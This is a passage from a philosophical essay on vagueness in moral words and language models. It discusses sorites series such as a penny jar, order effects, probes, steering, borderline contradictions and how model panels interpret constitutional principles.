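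The earlier answer changed the later one in all 22 models. Armstrong traced the effect to a single direction in each model's internal activity. Whatever the topic, "Yes" shifts the activity one way along this direction and "No" shifts it the other way. When he removed the direction, at most 17% of the effect remained. An earlier "Yes" made a later "Yes" more likely for some pairs of questions and less likely for others. Armstrong also pushed the activity a fixed distance along the direction. In three base models, the second answer moved opposite to the push for at most 21% of questions. In the instruction-trained versions of those models, it did so for between 14% and 49% of questions, and in another instruction-trained model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, for 96%. In that last model, changing only the system prompt, the general instructions at the start of a conversation, reversed the sign of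 the circuit that reads the direction.

Armstrong's questions didn't form a graded series, so the results don't show how a model would judge 200 pennies and then 201. They do confirm that an earlier verdict can influence a later one in the same conversation, as the comparison with Baumgaertner's system Recycle, whose boundary moves each time someone tests it, assumed. They also suggest that the direction of the influence is hard to predict.

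*AMEL* (2026) comes closest to testing models on a graded series. Three small models judged 21 items in a single conversation, moving from clear positives through ambiguous items to clear negatives. The probability of "no" rose from 0.07 to 1.0 by the fourteenth item, which the paper attributes to bias from the accumulating answers. But the probability should rise as the items get steadily worse, so the rise alone isn't evidence of bias. The paper found no significant bias over the whole series in this order. A second run that mixed positive and negative items did show a shift towards "no", but that result is evidence about mixed sequences, not graded ones. Without a run from the negatives back to the positives, we can't tell whether the switch between answers depends on direction.

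No study seems to have presented a model with a series of moral cases in both ascending and descending order within one conversation. *Think Before You Lie* varies how much one loses by being honest in a dilemma, which would make a suitable series, but it presents each case in isolation and lists the effects of sequence among the things it didn't test.

### Up and down the jar

The experiment would be easy to run. An investigator would ask a model about every number of pennies from 100 to 300, once in rising and once in falling order, keeping earlier answers in the conversation. Asking each question in a fresh conversation would give a baseline.

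In the invented model, each penny lowers the log-odds of "permissible" by 0.025, and in a fresh conversation the verdict changes between 200 and 201 pennies. Suppose that a previous answer of "permissible" adds 0.5 to the log-odds, that "not permissible" subtracts 0.5, and that only the latest answer counts. A shift of 0.5 is worth 20 pennies, so the verdict would stay "permissible" up to 220 when the numbers rise and "not permissible" down to 181 when they fall. The two cutoffs would be 40 pennies apart, and the verdicts on the numbers between them would depend entirely on whether the numbers were rising or falling.

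If the previous answer had the opposite effect, the verdicts would alternate between the two cutoffs instead of the cutoffs just changing places. Going up, the model would answer "permissible" as far as 180 and "not permissible" at 181. That answer would raise the log-odds of "permissible" at 182, and the verdicts would keep alternating up to 220. Contrast with earlier amounts, of the kind Parducci described, would move the cutoff without alternation. To separate the two influences, the investigator could replace the model's previous answers with a neutral word such as "noted", leaving only the earlier amounts. With open models, they could also remove the direction that Armstrong found and see whether the gap between the cutoffs closes.

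Raffman's 1994 theory suggests two further tests. The investigator could go up until the verdict changes, then immediately go back down to see whether the model now calls numbers impermissible that it has just called permissible. They could also ask about neighbours in pairs, 199 with 200, then 200 with 201. Raffman describes a pattern in which the verdict changes between pairs but never within one. A model that fits this pattern would call some number permissible in one pair and not permissible in the next.

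The experiment also needs a control, because a model's earlier answers might influence later ones whether or not the word is vague. Researchers could ask in the same conversation whether each amount is more than two dollars, which is true from 201 pennies up and has no borderline cases. If the model's answer to that question also changed at different amounts on the way up and on the way down, the gap for "permissible" would not be evidence that the boundary moves because the word is vague.

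## What an intermediate score measures

The invented model in the penny jar example gives "taking 160 pennies is permissible" a score of 0.73. Epistemicists, supervaluationists and degree theorists can each explain what that number measures, and each explanation fits the whole curve.

Start with an unknown cutoff, C. Suppose our uncertainty about C follows a logistic distribution, which is bell-shaped like the normal distribution but has slightly heavier tails. It is centred on 200.5 pennies and has a scale of 40, which sets its width. The probability that C is no higher than n pennies is then

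P(C ≤ n) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(n − 200.5)/40)).

Taking n pennies is permissible if C lies above n, so the probability that it is permissible is

P(C > n) = 1 − P(C ≤ n) = 1 / (1 + e^((n − 200.5)/40)) = s(n),

which is the penny curve. An epistemicist can therefore read 0.73 as the probability that the hidden limit lies above 160. As before, a supervaluationist can read it as the share of admissible cutoffs, spread out in the same way, that permit taking 160, and a degree theorist as the statement's degree of truth.

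The cutoff readings need small adjustments at the ends of the curve. An epistemicist who used this distribution would have to accept a 0.7% chance that even one penny is too many. A supervaluationist would have to discard the most extreme cutoffs, because the distribution has no end and otherwise no statement about the jar would be true on every sharpening. In the middle of the range, the curve gives no reason to prefer one reading over another.

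Linguists already use this kind of mathematics. *The Language of Generalization* (2016) treats general statements as vague claims about how common something is, and proposes that people understand them by reasoning about an uncertain threshold. It compares this to Williamson's epistemicism, but a listener can be unsure where a speaker is drawing the line today without believing that the language contains a hidden line.

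To find out what a score measures, one therefore needs evidence beyond the curve itself:

- the scores a model gives to compound sentences, for which the theories have different rules
- its answers when someone repeats or rewords the question
- the cutoffs that appear when a developer trains the network again
- its willingness to abstain

### "Tall and not tall"

If 0.503 is a probability or a share of sharpenings, then "taking 200 pennies is permissible and it isn't" has a value of 0. Under the minimum rule, its value is 0.497. Experiments have found that people often accept such sentences, although most philosophers have assumed that competent speakers reject them.

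Alxatib and Pelletier (2011), in *The Psychology of Vagueness*, showed 76 students a picture of five men in a police line-up, whose heights ranged from 5 feet 4 to 6 feet 6. The students marked four statements about each man as "true", "false" or "can't tell". These are their answers about the man of middle height, who was 5 feet 11:

| Statement | True | False | Can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| He is tall | 46.1% | 44.7% | 9.2% |
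| He is not tall | 25.0% | 67.1% | 7.9% |
| He is tall and not tall | 44.7% | 40.8% | 14.5% |
| He is neither tall nor not tall | 53.9% | 42.1% | 3.9% |

Only 3.9% of the students called both "he is tall" and "he is not tall" true, yet 44.7% accepted the two joined by "and". Under every rule considered so far, "A and B" cannot have a higher value than A or B alone, whether the values are probabilities, shares of sharpenings or degrees of truth. So the rate at which people accept a sentence does not directly measure any of these quantities.

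Alxatib and Pelletier explain the answers by supposing that people can understand "tall" strongly, as tall on every sharpening, or weakly, as tall on at least one. People normally choose the strong reading because it is more informative, and the man of 5 feet 11 then counts as neither tall nor not tall. But "tall and not tall" can never be true on the strong reading, so people switch to the weak one, and then it describes him well. Alxatib and Pelletier also think their results count against epistemicism. Someone who believed that the man was one or the other, without knowing which, should have answered "can't tell" to the simple statements and "false" to the contradiction, and few students did. An epistemicist can reply that the theory is about what "tall" means, which speakers can get wrong.

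In *Contradictions at the borders*, Ripley (2011) showed 149 students seven pairs of shapes, in which a circle came gradually closer to a square. Each student rated one sentence for every pair, such as "The circle is near the square and it isn't near the square", from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree). The average rating was highest for the third pair, at 4.1, which is close to the midpoint of the scale. Individual ratings were less moderate. Students' highest ratings were most often 7 and averaged 5.3. Because students reached their peaks at different pairs, averaging flattened the peaks, so the 4.1 is weaker evidence for half truth than it seems.

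A network's score could be the same kind of average, so a score near one half doesn't show that anyone who wrote its training text considered the statement half true.

Ripley's experiment also tested the idea that "near" changes its meaning halfway through the sentence. Some students rated "The circle both is and isn't near the square", where the word occurs only once, and they agreed just as much as those who rated the sentence that repeats it. By the reasoning behind Stanley's objection to contextualism, this rules out the possibility that "near" changes its meaning the way "now" does. But students might have judged the two halves in turn, by slightly different standards. Ripley defends the view that borderline contradictions are both true and false, so he has to explain why the ratings weren't even higher.

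Égré explains, without positing true contradictions, why people accept "tall and not tall". He derives this acceptance from the assumptions that people represent a height with some random error and compare it with a criterion that can shift. On this account, someone could accept the description while drawing a sharp line in every comparison.

The same experiment on language models is hard to find, and the nearest studies concern other kinds of sentence. *Neither True nor False* (2026) examines whether models represent truth-value gaps in statements about several things at once. "The pennies are Canadian" seems neither true nor false if half of them are, but not because "Canadian" is vague. *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) uses 85 prompts based on 17 familiar puzzles, with four possible labels: coherent, contradiction, paradox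 and underdetermined. One prompt describes a figure that is both a perfect square and a perfect circle. The same labels would suit borderline cases. A model that answered as many of the students did would label "a man of 5 feet 11 is tall and not tall" coherent and still label the square circle a contradiction.

Even that result would be weak evidence for degrees of truth, because people say "he is and he isn't" about borderline cases, and a model may have learned the expression from them. A better test sentence is "taking 170 pennies is permissible and taking 160 is not", which has a degree of 0.27 under the minimum rule but isn't something people say. A score near 0.27 would suggest that the model combines the two simple scores without regard to how they are related, and a score near 0 would suggest that it doesn't. Neither result could distinguish epistemicism from supervaluationism, because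 a probability distribution over one hidden cutoff gives every compound sentence about the jar the same value as a collection of cutoffs spread out in the same way.

### Asking again in other words

Some ways of measuring a model's uncertainty match its accuracy better than others. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) compared four methods on 1,000 multiple-choice questions in each of seven languages. The probability of the answer token matched accuracy best, followed by how often the model gave the same answer over repeated samples. Verbal hedges such as "probably" did worse, and confidence stated as a number did worst. The questions were factual, so the researchers could check whether answers given with 70% confidence were right 70% of the time, but nobody can check the score for 160 pennies in this way.

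A person's answers to a repeated question can vary even when the words are not vague. Égré and Spector (2024), in *Explaining vague language*, make this point against the economist Barton Lipman, who identified vagueness with describing the same thing differently on different occasions. Someone might call squares "rectangles" half the time and "rhombuses" the other half. Both words are precise and apply to every square, so the variation doesn't come from borderline cases.

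In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), van Nuenen and Sachdeva compared repeated questions with reworded ones. They took 2,939 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and had a model write nearly 30,000 altered versions. Some versions changed a trivial detail, some retold the story from another point of view, and some added a remark meant to persuade. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B then judged whether the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one was at fault.

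Trivial edits changed 7.5% of the verdicts, no more than changed when the models answered the original question again. Persuasive remarks changed 10.8%, and a new point of view changed 24.3%.

For 200 of the dilemmas, the researchers asked each model the original question 15 times. They calculated the model's uncertainty from 14 of the answers and used the remaining one as the baseline for checking whether a rewording flipped the verdict. The correlation between uncertainty and flips ranged from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek V3, so uncertainty accounts for only 5% to 24% of the variation in how often rewording flipped a verdict.

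The sampling method may have lowered these correlations. The researchers used a temperature of 0.4, which makes a model's answers more uniform than its scores imply. At that temperature, the invented model would call taking 160 pennies permissible 93% of the time instead of 73%, and a set of 15 answers would be unanimous about a third of the time. GPT-4.1's average uncertainty was so low that it must have given the same verdict all 15 times on at least 70% of the dilemmas, which left little variation in its uncertainty.

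Every theory predicts some correlation, because when the score is close to the threshold, a small shift is enough to change the verdict, whatever the score measures. The effect of point of view is more surprising. In 37.9% of the dilemmas, verdicts stayed the same after the trivial edits but flipped when the point of view changed. Two reviewers checked 100 of the altered stories and found that all of them kept the central conflict. A model may therefore have a separate score for each way of telling a dilemma instead of a single score for the dilemma itself.

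In one story, a man questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which makes her anxious. Three of the four models found no one at fault. The researchers then replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", and three models switched to blaming him. Stories like this may be unclear because values conflict or important facts are missing, so the switch doesn't show that "at fault" is vague.

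### Training again, and other people's models

Retraining could show whether a network's score measures the share of possible cutoffs under which an act is permissible. Suppose a developer trains the penny network 100 times and all the cutoffs fall between 185 and 215. All 100 networks then output "permissible" for 160 pennies, with scores from 0.65 to 0.80. A score of 0.73 wouldn't measure the share of networks that output "permissible" for 160, which is 100%. It would more plausibly measure how much people differ in what they write, which all the networks have learned about equally well. The experiment in which retrained toxicity detectors disagreed about a third of the statements doesn't settle this, because it didn't use a graded series.

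Models from different developers provide a rougher comparison, since they differ in much more than their random starting points. In *Not Self-Decidable*, Rhodes (2026) had Claude Sonnet, Claude Opus, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B sort the conditions that rules impose into those a fixed check can settle, such as "logs are retained for twenty-four months", and those somebody has to judge, such as "the disclosure is adequate". "Checkable" has borderline cases too, though it isn't a value predicate.

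On clear examples, agreement between pairs of models was 0.92 to 0.99, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. On 231 conditions from the European Union's AI Act and the rules of FINRA, which regulates American brokers, agreement fell to between 0.20 and 0.50. Rhodes describes the conflicting labels as confident, but the prompt didn't allow the models to express doubt.

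The disagreements seem to arise because GPT-4o and Llama ranked the conditions in much the same way but applied different cutoffs. GPT-4o classified 41 of the 231 conditions as checkable, and Llama classified 145 as checkable. Llama's 145 included 39 of GPT-4o's 41, compared with about 26 expected by chance. Llama was the stricter model on a set of 73 rules for an AI agent, though. It accepted 48, and GPT-4o accepted 62, including all but one of Llama's 48.

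Rhodes argues that the disagreement is a defect and not a reasonable response to unclear cases. He expects genuine ambiguity to produce hedging, to be spread evenly across the rules and to be stable under rewording. These expectations don't fit vagueness. Models that can't hedge have to draw a line somewhere, vague words cause trouble only in the middle of a range, and rewording should matter for cases close to a cutoff. Under one kind of rewording, Opus changed 33% of its borderline labels and 5% of its control labels, while GPT-4o changed 44% and 7%.

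But Rhodes's practical warning still holds. A company that lets one model decide which rules need judgment adopts that model's cutoff without knowing where it is. More detailed instructions with worked examples raised agreement to between 0.55 and 0.69 but didn't bring the labels closer to the reference answers. Those answers also came from a language model, so they are an uncertain standard.

### Undecided or divided

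An even split in a group's verdicts may mean that every member is undecided, or that half are sure of one answer and half of the other. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026) proposes DELTA, a measure for laws and policies that separates these possibilities. Its term "ambiguity" also covers vagueness.

Each rater answers two questions about a case: does the policy permit it, and does the policy prohibit it? Let q be 1 if the rater answers yes to the first question and 0 otherwise, and let q′ be the same for the second. The rater's judgment is

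x = (q + (1 − q′)) / 2.

This is 1 for a rater who thinks that the policy permits the case, 0 for one who thinks that it prohibits the case, and 0.5 for one who gives both questions the same answer. If m is the average judgment of all the raters, their disagreement about the case is

d = 4m(1 − m),

which is twice the probability that two verdicts drawn at random would conflict. The number splits exactly into two parts:

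d = (average of 4x(1 − x) over the raters) + 4 × (variance of x between the raters).

The first part measures indecision within raters and the second measures disagreement between them. A policy's DELTA score is the average of d over many cases. Suppose ten people judge whether the rules of the house permit taking 200 pennies:

| Judgments of the ten raters | Average | d | Within raters | Between raters |
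|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten undecided | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Five "permitted", five "prohibited" | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Four "permitted", four undecided, two "prohibited" | 0.6 | 0.96 | 0.40 | 0.56 |

A network trained on the first group's opinions and one trained on the second group's could both learn a score of 0.5.

One can also treat networks as the raters, but the split between indecision and disagreement then depends on whether x is a network's score or its verdict. At 195 pennies, the two networks from different training runs had scores of 0.53 and 0.46. If x is the score, more than 99% of d is indecision within the networks. If x is the verdict at a threshold of 0.5, one network classifies the act as permissible and the other doesn't, so all of d is disagreement between them.

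A judgment of 0.5 can also arise in several ways. Dong and colleagues give the example of a rule that students may not use AI for homework, and a student who uses AI to quiz herself. The rule neither prohibits nor clearly permits this because it doesn't address the case, so the uncertainty comes from a gap in the rule rather than a vague word. Answering yes to both questions and answering no to both also give the same score of 0.5. Alxatib and Pelletier's students were much more likely to reject both "tall" and "not tall" than to accept both (21.0% versus 3.9%), so anyone who uses DELTA to study vagueness should keep the two answers separate.

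Dong and colleagues also built a version in which language models play the raters. Its scores correlated substantially with those from human raters in the one domain compared, university rules on speech. Telling a model to adopt an identity produced too little variety, so they had it first write a paragraph about that person's values and concerns. The amount of disagreement between simulated raters therefore depends partly on the prompt. A good correlation between total scores also wouldn't show that the models are undecided about the same cases as people.

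The models' willingness to abstain also depends on the prompt. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave the models a dilemma with no instructions, 21.0% of the answers contained no verdict. When they gave instructions in a system message or asked for an explanation first, at most 2.0% did. The 21.0% is approximate because another model sorted the free-form answers into verdicts, and two people who did the same task agreed only 66% of the time.

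Models that reason in writing also show hesitation by rechecking their conclusions. They did so in 46% of the reasoning texts that van Nuenen and Sachdeva examined. If one model rechecked its conclusion about a dilemma, the others usually did too. On dilemmas with a lot of rechecking, the models agreed with one another 25% of the time, compared with 82% on those with little.

An abstention can mean that the case is borderline or that the model lacks information. *Exploiting Vagueness for Multi-Agent Consensus* (2016) illustrates the difference with the statement "Ethel is short". We learn roughly how tall Ethel is if we hear that she is borderline short, but nothing about her height if we hear only that nobody knows whether she is short. One could test whether a model makes this distinction by telling it either that nobody knows whether Ann took a permissible number of pennies or that the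 number was a borderline case, and then asking how many she took. If its estimates narrowed only when it was told the number was borderline, it would be treating "borderline" as different from "unknown". Epistemicists would also expect this result, since they think a borderline number lies close to the hidden cutoff.

### Moral concepts as directions

A score is the result of a long computation, and it may combine things that the network represents separately. The numbers in a layer's activity are the coordinates of a point in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. A linear probe gives each number a weight, and the weights define a direction in that space. Pushing the activity along such a direction, as Armstrong did, is called steering.

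In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) looked in 14 models for the moral concerns that psychology's Moral Foundations Theory distinguishes, such as care, fairness and loyalty. They computed a direction for each concern by taking a model's average activity on scenarios about that concern and subtracting its average on scenarios about the others, or about breaches of social convention. Steering the models along these directions changed their moral judgments in predictable ways.

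Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, measured the angles between such directions. Six probes each learned to tell sentences about one moral concern from neutral sentences. The average cosine between their directions was 0.26, an angle of about 75 degrees. For a comparable set of non-moral concepts, the average was only 0.013, which is close to a right angle. The moral directions are therefore distinct but have something in common, and Reblitz-Richardson leaves open whether that is morality or merely emotional charge.

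Liga and colleagues found that the parts of a network that produce moral verdicts are not specific to morality. They studied attention heads, components that bring information from earlier words to the current one. They ran each model on two versions of a phrase, such as comforting or mocking a crying child, then copied one head's output from one run into the other and measured how much the answer changed. In each of 14 models, they selected the ten heads that most affected the answer for moral phrases and tested them on phrases about imprudence, bad manners, ugliness and poor reasoning.

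When the prompt contained the word "morally", the ten heads accounted for the same share of the effect on these phrases as on moral ones. Without that word, their share for moral phrases was slightly lower. They also mattered for phrases in which something good or bad happens to a person and nobody's conduct is in question. Removing them eliminated 37 to 39% of the difference between the models' answers to acceptable and unacceptable scenarios in an established ethics benchmark, while removing ten random heads eliminated 1 to 3%. The researchers also found finer-grained features that seemed to distinguish moral prompts from neutral ones, but most of these responded to the word "morally" itself.

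These findings are compatible with those of Yu and colleagues, because a network can represent which concern an act raises and still use shared mechanisms to evaluate it. But they make a score for "cruel" harder to interpret. An act that is rude, unwise and slightly painful might get an intermediate score because the model rates it as generally bad, rather than because it is a borderline case of cruelty.

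### How cruel, how relevant or how certain

Suppose a probe for cruelty scores an act 0.6. The score could measure how cruel the act is, how relevant cruelty is to the description, or the probe's confidence that the act counts as cruel. Which of these it measures depends largely on the labels used to train the probe.

*BACH-V* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) trained probes for ten values, including equality, courage and curiosity. GPT-4o had scored each word or piece of a word in the training texts from 0 (completely irrelevant to the value) to 6 (highly relevant). A high reading therefore means that the value is relevant, so a story about somebody who runs away from a fire could get a high reading for courage. Reblitz-Richardson's probes have a similar limitation because they learned to separate sentences about care or harm from sentences about neither, which puts a rescue and a beating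 in the same category.

If the labels are "cruel" and "not cruel", the reading measures the probe's confidence, and its exact value may mean little. Reblitz-Richardson's probes have 2,049 adjustable numbers and only 64 training examples each, so a probe can usually classify every example correctly. Once it does, doubling all these numbers makes every prediction more confident and lowers the error that training tries to reduce. Longer training therefore pushes the readings towards 0 and 1. A new act may get 0.6 or 0.9 depending on when the researcher stopped training, although the order of the acts depends less on this.

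To find out what a reading measures, a researcher could choose descriptions on which the three possibilities come apart:

| Description | How cruel | Relevance of cruelty | Confidence that it is cruel |
|---|---|---|---|
| A guard tortures a prisoner for hours | extremely | high | near 1 |
| A guard slaps a prisoner for fun | moderately | high | near 1 |
| A guard refuses an order to torture a prisoner | not at all | high | near 0 |
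| A man teases a shy colleague about a haircut | borderline | fairly high | near 0.5 |
| A guard hurts a prisoner, for reasons nobody knows | unknown | high | near 0.5 |
| A guard fills in a tax return | not at all | none | near 0 |

A probe that measures relevance would give the refusal a high reading. One that measures confidence would give the torture and the slap nearly the same reading, and would not distinguish the teasing from the unexplained injury. Only a probe that measures how cruel an act is would give the torture a much higher reading than the slap. The researcher could then compare the series of injections that runs from a pinprick to agony with a second series in which the pain increases just as much but a surgeon causes it to save the patient's life. If the reading rose equally in both, the probe would be measuring pain.

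Borderline cases also matter when interpreting steering results. Zhang, Kang and colleagues found that steering changed the models' judgments about concrete events and decisions but not their interpretation of abstract descriptions of a value. They conclude that the abstract concepts are stable anchors. A simpler explanation may be that the models were already nearly certain about many of the abstract descriptions. The researchers tested concrete events only where the model wasn't already close to certain, but they don't mention doing the same for the abstract descriptions, half of which GPT-4o had written to be plainly about the value. Steering that adds 1 to the log-odds moves a score of 0.5 to 0.73, but it moves a score of 0.99 only to 0.996. The same intervention could therefore change scores a lot in unclear cases and very little in clear ones, even if the network represents both in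 the same way.

If a probe passed all these tests and its reading rose steadily from the pinprick to the agony, the network would represent how cruel an act is. It wouldn't follow that "this is cruel" is partly true of the acts in the middle. Epistemicists, supervaluationists and degree theorists all accept that height comes in degrees too, but they disagree about what makes it true that someone of a given height is tall.

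## Whether learned concepts avoid the problems of explicit definitions

Suppose someone tries to put into words what a perfect probe for cruelty would detect. They propose that an act is cruel if one person knowingly causes another pain of at least 7 on a ten-point scale without a good reason. This definition has four problems, and they affect almost every attempt to define a value word:

- It has counterexamples. Starving a dog is cruel, although a dog is not a person. If we add animals, we still have to deal with humiliation, which can be cruel without causing physical pain.
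- Its cutoff looks arbitrary. Nobody could explain why pain of 7 is enough and pain of 6.9 is not.
- Its terms are vague. "Good reason" has borderline cases, and so will any phrase that replaces it.
- It doesn't cover unforeseen cases. Imagine a drug that leaves people able to feel pain but makes them not mind it. Whoever wrote the definition never considered whether hurting someone who has taken the drug is cruel.

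A network that learned "cruel" from examples contains no definition of the word. Learning largely solves the problem of counterexamples, but it moves the vagueness of the defining terms elsewhere and mostly hides the problems of arbitrary cutoffs and unforeseen cases.

### Weighing features that nobody can list

*Rethinking Hart* (Zeifert, 2020) describes how the psychologist Eleanor Rosch challenged a long-held assumption in linguistics and psychology that every category has necessary and sufficient conditions, so that all its members are equal and its boundaries are rigid. Her experiments in the 1970s suggested that people judge many things by their similarity to a best example, or prototype. For example, people recognise birds easily without a list of features that fits every bird and nothing else. Penguins don't fly and kiwis hardly have wings. All birds have beaks and hatch from eggs,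 but so do some other animals.

The same value can require opposite conduct. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026), an essay comparing AI models with judges, gives the example of piety, which leads some people to cover their heads in prayer and others to uncover them. A network can handle this because it can weigh thousands of features and let the weight of one depend on the others. For example, pain counts towards cruelty and a surgeon's purpose counts against it, but the purpose counts much less if the surgeon had an anaesthetic and didn't bother to use it.

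A written checklist can't easily weigh many features together. Suppose that 31 features each count for or against calling an act cruel, and the majority decides. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, prove that a branching series of yes-or-no questions about an odd number d of features needs at least 2^((d−1)/2) endings to give the majority's verdict every time, which is 32,768 endings for 31 features. "Count the features and go with the majority" is itself a short definition, so the proof applies to checklists, not to definitions in general. But a network's features have unequal weights, affect one another and mostly have no names, and nobody knows how to put the way it combines them into a sentence.

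Some evidence suggests that models already apply value words much as a careful text would require. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), researchers wrote test questions that a constitution, a document about how an AI system should behave, was supposed to settle. One model answered 94.2% of 240 questions correctly without seeing the constitution and 98.3% with it, a difference of only about ten questions. Caputo describes an earlier experiment in which researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, trained a model using a single principle, roughly that it should do what is good for humanity. That model detected harmful content better than one trained on people's ratings. Such a short principle would be useless without an existing concept of harm, so the model must have acquired most of that concept from its earlier training.

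Both results concern cases that have a right answer. The researchers chose the 240 questions because the constitution settled them, so the high scores are evidence about clear cases, not borderline ones.

A network can still get a clear case wrong, as the toxicity detectors apparently did when they disagreed about statements that human annotators judged unanimously. One wrong verdict doesn't refute a learned concept the way one counterexample refutes a definition, and more training examples may correct the error. But we can find a network's mistakes only by testing it, whereas we can often find a definition's counterexamples by thinking about its wording.

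### Every rule splits a pair

Learning does much less about the arbitrary cutoff. Number the cases in a sorites series from 1 to N, and let v(n) be the verdict that some rule gives on case n. Suppose that v(1) is "permissible" and v(N) is "not permissible". If every case got the same verdict as the next one, then

v(1) = v(2) = … = v(N),

and the two ends would get the same verdict. They don't, so there is at least one number k for which v(k) and v(k + 1) differ.

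When applied to verdicts, the heap argument proves that any rule with the right verdicts at both ends of a series must give different verdicts to some pair of neighbouring cases, so the rule is not tolerant. The proof assumes only that the series is finite and that each case gets exactly one verdict, so it applies equally to a sentence in a statute, a committee and a neural network with a trillion weights.

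A network that is sensitive to many features still draws sharp boundaries. It might allow 200 pennies to someone who is short of a bus fare and only 90 to someone who wants them for a craft project. This is better than a single limit for everyone, but at each limit, one more penny still changes the verdict.

Adding the verdict "unclear" makes the problem slightly worse, because it can add a second split. The proof gives us a pair where "permissible" stops if we count "unclear" as "not permissible", and a pair where "not permissible" begins if we count it as "permissible". These pairs are different unless the rule somewhere jumps straight from "permissible" to "not permissible", so that "unclear" doesn't separate them. For example, if the invented model for the penny jar abstains on 113 to 288 pennies, it has one split between 112 and 113 pennies and another between 288 and 289. A rule that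 uses five labels must have at least four splits.

Random sampling removes the fixed split, but any single run through the series that starts with "permissible" and ends with "not permissible" still contains an adjacent pair with different verdicts. Only the position of the pair varies from run to run. The odds, on the other hand, stay the same from run to run, and they have to change along the series. If a score falls from a to b over N − 1 steps, at least one step must lower it by

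(a − b) / (N − 1)

or more, because smaller steps couldn't add up to the whole fall. The penny curve falls by 0.993 over 4,999 steps, so at least one penny must lower the score by about 0.0002.

A smooth score therefore breaks strict tolerance, but it satisfies a weaker form, like Smith's closeness applied to scores instead of truth, because no single step changes it much. The weaker form may be enough if the consequences can be gradual too. A householder could ask each person to repay a share that rises smoothly with the number of pennies they took, and would then treat each person much like the next in the series. But a library either keeps a book or removes it, and any fixed rule that turns scores into yes-or-no decisions will again separate two nearly identical cases.

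A notice on the jar that says "no more than 20" is visibly arbitrary, and anyone who reads it can complain. The network's limit of 200 is no easier to justify, but people may not realise it exists because nobody chose it or wrote it down.

### Vague terms in the examples and the instructions

Someone who defines "good reason" will use other vague terms, and defining those will require still more. In a passage that Caputo quotes, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart observed that rules of interpretation can reduce uncertainty but not eliminate it, because they also use general terms that need interpreting.

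A network avoids the regress of definitions in one respect, because it can apply a word without defining it. But the people who labelled its examples were applying the same vague word, so the labels reflect their uncertainty and disagreement. Developers also increasingly give models written principles to follow, and these principles contain the same vague terms.

He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, measured how much such principles leave open. They took 56 rules from the constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in 2023. A panel of five open-weight models then judged whether the chatbot's responses in real conversations complied with each rule. The measure of a rule's ambiguity in a conversation is the entropy of the panel's verdicts,

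D = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y),

where p(y) is the share of the panel that gives verdict y. With five models and two possible verdicts, D is 0 if they all agree, 0.72 if they split four to one, and 0.97 if they split three to two. Like DELTA, the measure can't by itself distinguish a vague word from other sources of disagreement.

At least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations for 20 of the 56 rules, and in over 85% of them for a rule that responses must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit".

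He and colleagues then tried two remedies borrowed from law. Courts have principles for reading statutes, such as keeping narrowly to the text or following its broader purpose. The researchers turned these into 12 instructions and tested them on the five most disputed rules, using 5,000 conversations. The panel usually agreed more when every model had the same instruction than when none had any. The researchers argue that narrowing the range of permitted readings can't raise the entropy, but this isn't true in general. If nine of twelve readings favour "complies" and three don't, the entropy is 0.81. It rises to 1 if the restriction leaves three readings on each side. In the experiment, some instructions helped little, and agreement on the rule about humanity's benefit improved under only a few of them.

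The other remedy was to rewrite the rules. This time a single model served as all the interpreters, using each of the 12 instructions in turn, and a smaller model proposed new wordings. The researchers chose revisions that lowered the entropy and that most of the seven human reviewers judged had not substantially changed the meaning. The table gives the average entropy over the 5,000 conversations.

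| Subject of the rule | Original requirement | Entropy | Revised requirement | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torture, slavery and cruelty | discourage and oppose | 0.265 | not promote or condone | 0.027 |
| Privacy, family and property | respect | 0.345 | not infringe | 0.096 |
| Freedom of thought and religion | respect | 0.317 | contain nothing that violates | 0.051 |
| Threats to humanity | minimize | 0.413 | prioritize actions that reduce | 0.033 |
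| Long-term risks to humanity | minimize | 0.337 | prioritize actions that reduce | 0.016 |

These reductions are large, but they probably have little to do with vagueness. "Cruelty" occurs in both versions of its rule, so the revision didn't make the word more precise. More likely, the revision removed a doubt about when the rule applies. A response about baking bread doesn't oppose cruelty, and interpreters could disagree about whether the original rule required it to. The response plainly doesn't promote cruelty either, so it complies with the revised rule. The new rule is better drafted but weaker, because a model may now discuss torture without opposing it.

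An average over everyday conversations is also poor evidence about borderline cases, since few of those conversations are close to borderline. The five penny networks with cutoffs ranging from 150 to 260 disagree about 110 numbers, yet their average entropy over all 5,000 numbers is only 0.018, lower than for four of the five revised rules. If a developer moved all five cutoffs to 200, the networks would all classify taking 200 pennies as permissible and taking 201 as impermissible. The entropy would then fall to zero, as it would for any shared cutoff, however arbitrary. He and colleagues acknowledge that greater consistency doesn't guarantee that a rule is being applied as its makers intended.

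Models must also combine principles, and a list of principles doesn't specify how. Clifford and colleagues studied constitutions that language models had written to explain people's choices between pairs of chatbot answers. They had a language model read each whole constitution and choose an answer, then compared this with having a model judge which answer each principle favoured and taking the majority. The two methods chose the same answer 73% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Revising the principles using cases where they had failed raised the agreement to 78%. Clifford and colleagues conclude that a constitution is "not yet an executable decision rule".

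Much of this disagreement would remain if every principle were precise. "Prefer the shorter answer" and "prefer the answer with more examples" can conflict in a clear case, and the list doesn't rank them. But models also differed over single principles. When two models both rated a principle as relevant, they agreed about which answer it favoured about 72% of the time. Repeated runs of the same model agreed about 80% of the time, so they disagreed about seven tenths as often as different models did.

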